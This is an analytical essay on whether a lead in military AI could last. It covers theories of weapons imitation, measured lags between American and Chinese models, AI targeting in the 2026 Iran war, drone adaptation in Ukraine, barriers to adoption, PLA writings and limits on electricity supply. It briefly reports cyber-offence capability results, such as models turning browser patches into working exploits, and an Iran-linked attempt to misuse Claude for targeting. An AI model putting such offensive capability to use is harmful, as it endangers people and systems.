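Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think imitating advanced weapons has become much harder. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares Germany's imitation of British battleships before 1914 with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. Germany succeeded quickly because its existing shipyards and steelworks could do most of what the new ships required. China struggled, especially with engines, even though it had stolen much American design data. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Much of the knowledge needed to make these components work together is unwritten and held by experienced engineers, so hackers can't steal it.

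An AI model is unusual because a stolen copy works as well as the original, even if the thief has none of the developers' experience. Advanced chips are much harder to copy, because making them takes some of the world's most complicated machinery and a great deal of unwritten know-how. On the Gillis' reasoning, a lead in chips should therefore last much longer than a lead in models. A drone or missile that carries a model falls somewhere in between.

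Stephen Biddle doubts that technology decides many battles. In *Military Power* (2004) he argued that results since 1918 have depended mainly on whether an army uses cover, spreads out, coordinates its weapons and defends in depth. In March 1918 German infantry broke through British trenches with roughly the weapons that had failed for three years, because it attacked in a new way. A British offensive in Normandy in July 1944 stalled against a deep German defence despite a huge superiority in tanks and aircraft. Biddle attributes the lopsided result of the 1991 Gulf War to the combination of advanced American weapons and Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions. If he is right, better AI would be devastating against a badly trained army but much less so against a well-trained one. His argument would no longer hold if AI sensors could find even troops who do everything right, and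 it is not yet known whether they will.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity in *Engines of Power* (2023). Both are general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy. They argue that such technologies change warfare broadly but late, and that much of the effect is indirect, through more productive factories and better-trained workers. Armies that can draw on a large civilian industry in the technology gain the most. A state could therefore invent the best AI and lose the military benefit to a country that used AI more widely. The delay would make a lead less likely to be permanent, because rivals would have decades to respond, but a lead that rested on a whole economy would be hard to copy, as Britain's was.

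These accounts differ on what matters most in war, but none gives much reason to expect a lasting advantage from the AI model alone. A lasting AI lead would more likely come from chips, factories, power supply or a military that is unusually good at reorganising itself.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Five cases is a very small sample, and anyone choosing them already knows how they turned out. Some of the dates are also debatable. The table dates the end of the American lead in precision weapons to around 2015, when Russia fired long-range cruise missiles into Syria, but 2023, when the Houthi attacks began, is equally defensible.

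Counting only leads that have ended also leaves out any that continue. Horowitz says that the United States remains far ahead of China in undersea warfare, decades after it took the lead. Nobody can tell whether that lead is permanent or will eventually end.

Even if one ignores these problems, five endings out of five prove little. A textbook formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next case will go the same way as

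(5 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 6/7 ≈ 86 per cent.

That leaves a one-in-seven chance that the next lead does not end. The rule assumes that the next case resembles the others and that every rate of failure was equally likely before the cases were counted, so the figure shows only that five cases are too few to rule out a lasting lead.

A more serious difference is that none of these technologies improved itself. The theories of imitation also assume that people have to learn how to build and use a new weapon. AI that could do this learning might help a follower catch up sooner, or help the leader extend its lead before the follower had reorganised, and past cases don't show which would happen.

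### The gap between today's models

The present lead is easier to measure. Most estimates compare models that the public can use and express the gap as a lag, meaning how many months after the leader the follower reaches a given level. Many compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This roughly compares the United States with China, because the best American models are closed and nearly all leading Chinese models are open.

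Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single index. Every top-scoring model on this index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open and closed models for each day since January. The open models trailed by four months on average, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to 2025. The four-month estimate is generous to open models because it counts one as caught up unless the data clearly show it is worse. If an open model must score higher to count, the lag is six months.

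The index offers another way to check this. The average gap was 8 points, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a separate analysis by Epoch AI. At that pace, the leaders need

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

to gain 8 points. Four months is therefore probably the low end.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had placed the model roughly level with the American models of that spring. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI also sees the gap widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda. But some of CAISI's tests are private, and Epoch AI accepts that open models tend to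 do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones.

Cyber skills may be more relevant for military purposes than a general score. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, with results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and on longer simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

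On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On the long attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. However, the simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than cyber skills. It also doesn't know whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two American models made in April 2026.

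A more recent estimate suggests the narrowing may not have continued. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind.

| Measured by | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | About 8 months |
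| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open model and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because of their methods. AISI compares release dates, so its figure is the lag on the day the follower's model comes out. The lag then grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model. Epoch AI's daily average for general ability includes this growth between releases.

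This pattern also explains why headlines change so much. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the best American models in one test of web-page coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the race as now tied. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world that month, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September. By then, British and American government testers had also found it well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder, though CAISI notes that this result comes from a single test with 41 tasks.

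A small gap in scores can also go with a lag of many months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that in April, Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent and described the gap as largely closed. In the same month, CAISI measured a lag of eight months.

These figures are an early test of Anthropic's prediction that nobody would catch the leading companies of 2025 and 2026. So far the followers have stayed within about eight months of the leaders, and the gap has not clearly grown or shrunk. The prediction could still come true, since it concerns what happens after 2026.

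### From a lag in models to a lag in military power

The gap between two armies can differ from a seven-month lag in released models. Epoch AI points out that companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or business reasons, so the leader may be further ahead than the tests show. A government with early access to such a model would have a longer lead than any public index could measure.

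A military lead also depends on how quickly each army puts new models into service, which can matter more than the lag between the models. If the leader's army takes two years to adopt a new model and a rival seven months behind takes one year, the rival's soldiers will have an equivalent model after 7 + 12 = 19 months, five months before the leader's soldiers. If the leader took one month, as the Pentagon intends, and the rival still took a year, the leader's soldiers would have the model 18 months before the rival's.

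Many military tasks don't require the newest model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, despite its lag, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to run than the American model it matched. At list prices, one attempt at AISI's long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the American model. A follower with enough chips and electricity might make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it, at least on tasks where a failed attempt has no consequences.

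AI models are only one part of military strength. A state seven months behind in AI may be ahead in shipbuilding or drone production, and RAND's calculations suggest that greater numbers can make up for much of a disadvantage in quality.

### When seven months could be enough

A seven-month lead is very short by historical standards. The American nuclear monopoly lasted about seven times as long, and even that was too short for the United States to gain lasting control over anyone. But how much a leader can do in seven months depends on how fast it is advancing.

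If AI made research ten times faster, as in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's cautious case, a seven-month lag would equal almost six years of progress at the old rate, even if the follower sped up too. The leader could use this advantage most easily in tasks done almost entirely by software, such as breaking into networks or analysing intelligence. The advantage would help much less with missiles and factories, which take years to build.

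The index shows little sign of such an acceleration so far. Epoch AI describes its rise since September 2024 as a straight line. But nobody knows how much research or military value an additional point represents, so useful work could be growing faster than the straight line suggests.

The lag also depends partly on how much access the leader allows to its model, since distillation requires that access. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling advanced American models, according to The Korea Times. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could stretch China's lag to as much as nine months.

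A leader could try to extend its lead by keeping its best models secret. Rivals could not distil them, though they could still try to steal the weights. But the leader's companies would lose the customers who pay for the next generation of chips and data centres. Foreign governments would also have to guess how far behind they were, since every measurement of the gap relies on models that testers can use.

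## What AI did in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and how armies adopt it

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces used a frontier AI model in a large war for the first time. As far as outsiders can tell, most of Iran's weapons used no AI. The war was therefore a test of what a very wide lead in military AI was worth, at least with the AI of early 2026. Ukraine's war with Russia is a different test, because the two sides have had similar technology and have copied each other for years.

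### What Maven and Claude did

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding targets and planning strikes. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, said the system draws on about 170 sources of intelligence. He said its core is still computer vision, software that finds, labels and tracks objects in pictures. He thinks it is fair to ask how much of the rest is AI and how much is ordinary software for combining data.

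Claude lets officers question Maven in plain English, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains. The Washington Post's sources said that while planners prepared the attack on Iran, Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system also analysed the results of strikes, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the Post's report. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell reporters how well the system performed, so much of the public account comes from unnamed officials.

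The best figures on speed are in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Jake Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. According to an official it cites from the agency that analyses satellite pictures for the Pentagon, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude was added.

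American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, far fewer than 5,000. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* puts the total after six days at just over 2,000. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimate reported by Newsmax. Even on the busiest day, they struck only about as many targets as computer vision could have processed without Claude. The comparison is rough, because staff may process many targets they later reject. But it suggests that the number of aircraft and missiles, or the time commanders took to approve strikes, soon limited the campaign more than the supply of targets did.

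The American command in the region said that a person still approved each strike. Shanahan explained that software may help find a target, but an officer has to nominate it and a senior commander decides whether to hit it. For a target that suddenly appears, the whole process can take less than ten minutes. He worried that pressure to find more targets would turn approval into rubber-stamping. An air strike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers. The strike is under formal investigation, and it is not publicly known whether AI played a part. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

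The war also showed how much the Pentagon depends on private suppliers. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump announced that government agencies had six months to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had objected to the use of its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The armed forces kept using it in the meantime, and the Pentagon named Google, OpenAI and xAI as possible replacements. If any of the three can replace Claude, the military advantage doesn't depend on one exceptional model, and a rival wouldn't need Claude to match it.

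### What 13,000 strikes achieved

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at CNAS, argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the Iran war shows American technological dominance is ending. He describes a 39-day conflict that stopped on 8 April. In that time the United States carried out over 13,000 strikes, and Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region.

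Other sources broadly support the American figure. Steckler also gives more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, which fits the CSIS estimate. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, has the total reaching 13,000 about a week earlier. The Iranian figures are harder to reconcile with the rest of Scharre's article. He calls today's missile defences effective, but he writes that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 missiles and drones, only about a quarter of the 6,600 that Iran launched. The count of interceptions is probably incomplete.

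By conventional measures, the campaign went very well for the attackers. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within a day and controlled the skies. Shanahan said Iran's regular forces "were decimated right off the bat". Seven American service members died, and Iran destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. One was a $300 million E-3 radar plane, which left the United States with 15 E-3s.

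But the Iranian government survived, and Khamenei's son now leads it. In June, Scharre wrote that it still had a "stranglehold" over the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for the Gulf's oil. The fighting did not end for good in April either. In late November, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers using the strait.

Shanahan thinks Iran knew it would lose a conventional war and decided at the start to fight an economic one instead, using thousands of cheap drones. Most of them simply flew to preprogrammed coordinates. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, said Iran soon concentrated its attacks on the tanker aircraft, radars and communications that American airpower needs, and on the Gulf's oil and gas industry.

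Iran also made defence expensive. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, and a Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates. The cost-exchange ratio depends heavily on which interceptor the defender has, assuming that one is enough for each drone:

| Interceptor | Price | Defence cost per $1 of drones, at $35,000 each | Defence cost per $1 of drones, at $7,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
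| Patriot | $4 million | $114 | $571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $3.60 | $18 |
| Merops | $15,000 | $0.43 | $2.10 |

The United States has used roughly half of its Patriots and 50 to 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, and Scharre expects replacing them to take years. Merops, the cheapest of the three systems, uses AI. If the United States could buy enough Merops systems, this modest use of AI might do more against Iran's strategy than faster targeting did.

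### Whether the war levelled the field

The United States led for decades in stealth and precision weapons, but Scharre thinks it has no comparable lead in cheap drones or AI and can't gain one. Anyone can buy the parts for a drone, and Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. He expects AI to spread faster than armies can learn to use it, so advantage would depend on who adopts it first. He cites Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the two sides' technology differed by less than three years on average. A summary of his views in Foreign Affairs' *The End of American Military Dominance?* (2026) says that Iran, the weaker side, appears to have come out ahead.

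The Iran war supports McAuliffe's claims about drones better than his claims about AI. Iran held out with weapons that had no AI, so its success doesn't show that AI helps the weaker side. There are some signs that Iran is gaining access to AI, however. According to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces. Both sides had therefore turned to the same company's model within a few months, though the attempt doesn't show that Iran has a working targeting system. McAuliffe also mentioned credible early reports that Russia, which builds drones to Iranian designs, is supplying Iran with versions that have AI guidance.

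One reply to Scharre is that American losses were small. The United States lost seven people and eight aircraft in a campaign of 13,000 strikes, and would have lost far more if the two sides had been evenly matched. Scharre accepts that the United States dominated the skies and is far more powerful than Iran "by every metric".

A better reply, I would say if this were a debate about Iran alone, concerns the aims of the war.

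Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at Carnegie, told O'Connor that targeting systems exist to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Other former officials said the AI largely worked as programmed. Steckler compares the campaign with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was also a poor measure of success. If bombing alone could not bring down the Iranian government or reopen the strait, better targeting software would not have helped much.

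On either reply, the United States had an advantage in battle and failed to make it decisive, but the two lead to different expectations for the next war. If cheap drones caused the failure, cheap interceptors could restore much of the American advantage. If the aims were at fault, the same forces might already be able to achieve more limited ones.

Scharre allows that an advantage in computing power may spread less easily. He compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age, and expects a country's total compute to determine its strength in AI. He therefore wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and a crackdown on distillation. He hopes to extend a three-month lead to 18 months, which he describes as a small lead in a constant race.

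Theories of permanent advantage rely on much stronger AI than the United States used in the Iran war. Maven and Claude sped up an existing job, but they did not design new weapons or find every Iranian launcher. A system that could do those things might have produced a different result. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could kill its leader on the first day without risking a nuclear strike on an American city. China or Russia could see the same opening attack as the start of an attempt to disable its nuclear forces.

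### Measure and countermeasure in Ukraine

In Ukraine neither side has kept a technological lead for long. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) concluded that drones had changed the battlefield without giving either army a decisive edge, because each quickly adopted what worked for the other. Its main example is the first-person-view drone, a small racing drone that a pilot steers into its target using video from its camera. Ukraine pioneered these attacks after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Russia caught up in less than a year and a half, using the same weapon against Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023.

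These drones depend on a radio link, so both armies learned to jam it. One answer was to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone as it flies. Jammers can't affect the signal in the cable, but its length limits the drone's range to about 10 kilometres, according to CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*. Russia was first to use them this time. Ukrainian specialists reported finding such a drone in March 2024, and Russian units were using them widely in the Kursk region later that year. Ukrainian units had their own in growing numbers by early 2025, roughly a year after the first report. Part of the delay came from senior Ukrainians, who, the analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler, at first resisted fibre-optic drones because they seemed low-tech.

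Ukraine's other answer to jamming was to let the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot chooses a target, and on-board software keeps the drone pointed at it over the last few hundred metres if the link fails. CSIS found in March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. Suppose the drone itself costs $500, and take the middle of each range:

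Without the module: $500 / 0.15 ≈ $3,300 for each drone that reaches its target

With the module: $800 / 0.75 ≈ $1,070 for each drone that reaches its target

The module makes each drone 60 per cent more expensive but cuts the cost of reaching a target by about two thirds. Reaching a target is not the same as destroying it, and Steckler notes that the strikes are still imprecise. This is a large gain from a small amount of AI, but it is hard to keep an enemy from getting it too. Nvidia's small Jetson processors, which can run such software, have been found in both Ukrainian and Russian drones, although Russia has to get them on the grey market.

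Some of the countermeasures need no electronics. Both armies use inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. As drones became good at finding vehicles, Russian troops began to carry supplies on donkeys and horses. Nick Reynolds, a British military analyst quoted by CSIS, puts the battlefield learning cycle at six weeks. That figure probably applies to small changes, such as new radio frequencies or software updates, since the two new types of drone took about a year to copy.

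Some technologies spread more slowly. Russia had better purpose-built military drones than Ukraine, such as the Orlan-10 for surveillance, and CNAS found that Ukraine could not fully close the gap because the technology had no civilian source. This fits Horowitz's view that innovations with a large civilian market are the easiest to copy.

Another part of the 2024 CNAS finding, that small drones could not match the destructive power of artillery, is out of date. An August 2025 article in Foreign Affairs (2025) credited Ukrainian drones with 90 per cent of destroyed Russian armoured vehicles and 80 per cent of Russian casualties. Eric Schmidt, a co-author, has companies that make drones for Ukraine, so he has an interest in such figures. But Scharre also says that drones have replaced artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties. CNAS's explanation for the lack of a decisive edge has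 held up better, since drones have become far more deadly but neither side has broken the stalemate with them.

Most of these drones still need skilled pilots. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day and trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Feldstein said at the June panel that one Ukrainian operator might control five to ten drones at once, and that he knew of no true AI-controlled swarm anywhere. The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence of how fast armies copy cheap devices with simple AI. It is much weaker evidence about a system that needs a frontier model and a large data centre, because a rival could not assemble such a system from grey-market parts.

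### Why the American armed forces adopt AI slowly

Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve a new unmanned system, and can now do it in as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk that new equipment would fail, the soldier answered, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." The United States has more money and better AI companies but finds this kind of change much harder. Its Army, for example, took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

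Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorted the obstacles into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his case study. He also considered which obstacles would disappear in a war with an opponent as strong as China.

| Barrier | Example | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models run about 30 per cent worse on drone-sized computers than in the laboratory | More money and talent would help, but perhaps not with the hardest problems |
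| Culture | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucracy | Separate offices managed one drone and its warhead | Much faster decisions |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Most resistance would disappear |
| Industry | American drones need batteries, chips and rare earths from China | Output would rise, but key parts would still be missing |
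| Testing | An unmanned helicopter needed six years of work between its first flight and its clearance | Shorter tests, with a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI update during fighting with the Houthis because he was unsure of it | Still difficult |
| Oversight | Pilots have waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Faster approval, but people would still decide |

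Steckler saw the cultural problem himself. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow, which took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could handle. Units began to leave their Shadows at home when they went to war. But the Army rewarded officers who reported success, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army ended the pairing only in 2025.

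In 2023 the Pentagon tried to get around its own bureaucracy with Replicator, a project to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025, the project had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled against jamming in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Ukrainian drones are cheaper partly because their makers use cheap Chinese parts, which American rules restrict, and because a factory worker in Ukraine earns about a tenth of an American wage.

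Armies sometimes adopt weapons more quickly. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone, and American forces were using it against Iran less than a year later. The company's engineers had reverse-engineered the design from Iran's Shahed. A country that leads in AI can still lag in other areas, as the world's strongest military did when it copied a weapon from a country it was about to defeat in the air.

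Software avoids some of these obstacles because it doesn't need a factory. Maven spread through much of the armed forces while Replicator was falling short. Scharre reports that the Pentagon has given three million people access to language models and that more than a million have used them. This is progress towards Hegseth's aims, but having used a chatbot is weak evidence of adoption. Steckler argues that the United States processed targets faster in the Iran campaign without changing how it fights. Software also needs computing capacity and trained users who trust it. He says grid limits and local opposition are already delaying computing capacity in parts of the United States.

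He thinks the urgency of war would come too late to solve the hardest problems. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. In May 2023 it agreed to supply Ukraine with F-16s, a mature fighter that many air forces already fly, but the first ones did not arrive until August 2024, and pilots needed several more months to use them well. The technology an army has built and practised with before a war may therefore matter more than its laboratories' latest inventions.

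### What Chinese officers write about AI

China would be the most important test of whether a rival adopts AI faster, but its army has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders must judge it largely by what it publishes. The RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The articles came from 16 journals where Chinese military researchers often publish.

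Chinese leaders describe military modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation means having enough modern weapons, and "informatization" means connecting them and collecting their data. The third stage, "intelligentization", means using AI to manage that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Xi Jinping wants a world-class military by mid-century, and one professor at a military university writes about opening a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries.

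Most of the research concerns the kill chain. Two officers from an air defence brigade describe a system, rather like a taxi app, in which commanders would publish a live list of targets and software would assign each one to the most suitable weapon available. Other articles cover coordinating groups of drones, keeping data flowing despite interference, and combining information from land, sea, air and space. Fewer studies cover logistics, but the press often reports on plans for automated warehouses, self-driving supply vehicles and software that predicts when equipment will break.

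AI needs data from realistic conditions, and researchers acknowledge that China has little of it for underwater operations or complex air combat. They suggest collecting more in exercises, generating artificial data, and designing models that learn from small samples. Artificial data is of limited help because a simulated enemy does what its programmers expect.

Chinese military writers have also long complained of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy their forces or cope with surprises. Officers who use AI must also ask it good questions and notice when it is wrong. The army's newspaper compares AI with a violin and says "what really matters is the skill of the player". Proposed remedies include standard courses and sending officers to work on large civilian projects that use AI. China might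 be tempted to use more advanced AI to make up for weak commanders, but those commanders would also be the least likely to catch its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues found a wide gap between these ambitions and visible practice. Units in several regions have reported using AI to manage supplies, and many accounts describe its use in education and simulated training. The review found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of weapons. Chinese state television has since shown a test in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones. That is far more than any operator has controlled in Ukraine, but the drones in the test did not face a determined enemy with jammers.

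The gap could be smaller or larger than it looks. China may keep its most advanced work secret, and only summaries of some articles were available. But news reports tend to leave out failures. The review ends in July 2025, so it predates the newest models and the Iran war, which gave China's planners a detailed example of AI targeting to study.

China and the United States have almost opposite weaknesses. China makes over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones and could probably build far more in a war, but it has little combat data and few commanders with experience of using AI. The United States has both, and experience is harder to steal than an AI model. But it may not be making full use of this advantage. Steckler quotes an Army project manager who said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape", and a Navy official says the fleet captures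 only a tiny share of the data its warships produce.

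## Whether electricity supply limits AI in the United States and China

China builds power plants much faster than the United States, which, like its factories, gives it an advantage in a long competition. Some people expect this difference to decide which country leads in AI. Bazilian and Matisek compare electricity today with oil a century ago, when Winston Churchill switched the British navy from domestic coal to imported oil. They think national power will increasingly depend on the ability to generate, store and deliver electricity. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026) says AI's next bottleneck "may be electricity, not chips". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has used the same reasoning to argue that China will win the AI race, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), which disputes the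 argument.

Calling electricity a "bottleneck" can mean that a shortage could delay new data centres, make them more expensive, or set a hard ceiling that more money or time would not raise. Only a ceiling would end a leader's growth, yet writers on the subject easily shift between these meanings. The full title of CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, for instance, warns that power could put a ceiling on American innovation.

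### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. The United States and China account for about 70 per cent of this consumption, according to Columbia Business School. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts and about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. These figures include data centres not used for AI, but consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 17 per cent for all data centres.

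Individual data centres are also growing quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the largest site would need more than 7 gigawatts by early 2029. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives that figure as the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. Developers could avoid needing that much power in one place by training a model at several sites linked by fibre-optic cable.

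Data centres now use 4 to 5 per cent of American electricity, and forecasts of their share in 2030 vary widely. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* expects about 9 per cent. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* cites a national laboratory's estimate of 11.8 per cent, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, gives 9 to 17 per cent, a range 60 per cent higher than EPRI's previous one. Epoch AI once considered more than 50 gigawatts of American AI capacity plausible by 2030, and now uses a figure of 100.

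RAND gave a still higher forecast in February 2025, estimating in a newsletter kept by the Archive of Political Emails that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030. That is three times the average demand the IEA now expects from all data centres. Part of the gap exists because RAND's figure measures capacity, which is always higher than a data centre's average use. But the IEA also says that equipment shortages have made faster growth less likely. Its lower forecast could therefore be a sign that electricity is holding AI back, and does not prove that supply is adequate.

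### What China can build

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In 2024 it added 429 gigawatts of capacity and the United States added 51, according to the newsletter writer ruima. The Delaware Valley Journal gives the same figure for China but says it was ten times the American one, while ruima's figures make it about eight times. The two sources probably counted American plants differently. OpenAI has urged the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

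Those 429 gigawatts are worth much less to a data centre than they seem, because 83 per cent of them were wind and solar. Epoch AI divides solar capacity by five when it estimates how much data-centre demand the panels could support. Applying the same discount to wind as well gives

0.83 × 429 / 5 ≈ 71 gigawatts.

China also added 54 gigawatts of coal and gas plants, which can run at any hour. The United States installed about 40 gigawatts of solar in 2024, so discounting solar for its intermittent output reduces the US total too, and China's additions remain far larger.

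David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that China's consumption grows each year by more than Germany's entire consumption, which is roughly 500 terawatt-hours. One year of that growth would power every data centre in the world in 2025. Factories and households already use most of the new electricity, so most of it isn't available for AI. But even a very large data-centre programme would add only modestly to what China's power industry already builds. American power companies are starting to expand again after two decades of flat demand, and Bazilian and Matisek cite a forecast that consumption will rise 20 per cent by 2030.

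China has more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but this has not so far given it the lead in AI computing. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's count for 2025, which put 75 per cent of the computing power of AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar American share and adds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. These figures are strong evidence about the effect of electricity supply in the past, when AI needed a small share of either country's supply, but weaker evidence about 2030.

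### Why electricity is scarce in a country with plenty

Before a power plant joins the American grid, the grid operator must simulate how the plant will change the flow of power and decide which lines and transformers need upgrading. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* calls this process the main obstacle. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

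Grid operators handle connection requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for them. Developers therefore file speculative requests, or ask to connect the same project in several places to see which offer is best. They have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests they made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects further back in the queue, which lengthens the wait and encourages more speculative requests.

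Data centres wait in a separate queue. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were seeking connections to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Many of these projects will also never be built, but the grid operator can't tell in advance which ones.

Much of the grid's capacity usually goes unused, because engineers built it for a few extreme hours a year. Texas uses this spare capacity by letting new power plants connect before grid upgrades are finished, provided that they switch off when the lines are full. Other American grids offer the same choice, but developers of 87 per cent of the capacity in the queues prefer to wait for a guaranteed connection, because without one they lose the payments that plants receive for being available at peak times. The shortage in these places comes from rules that a government could change, whereas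 changing rules would do little to relieve a shortage of turbines.

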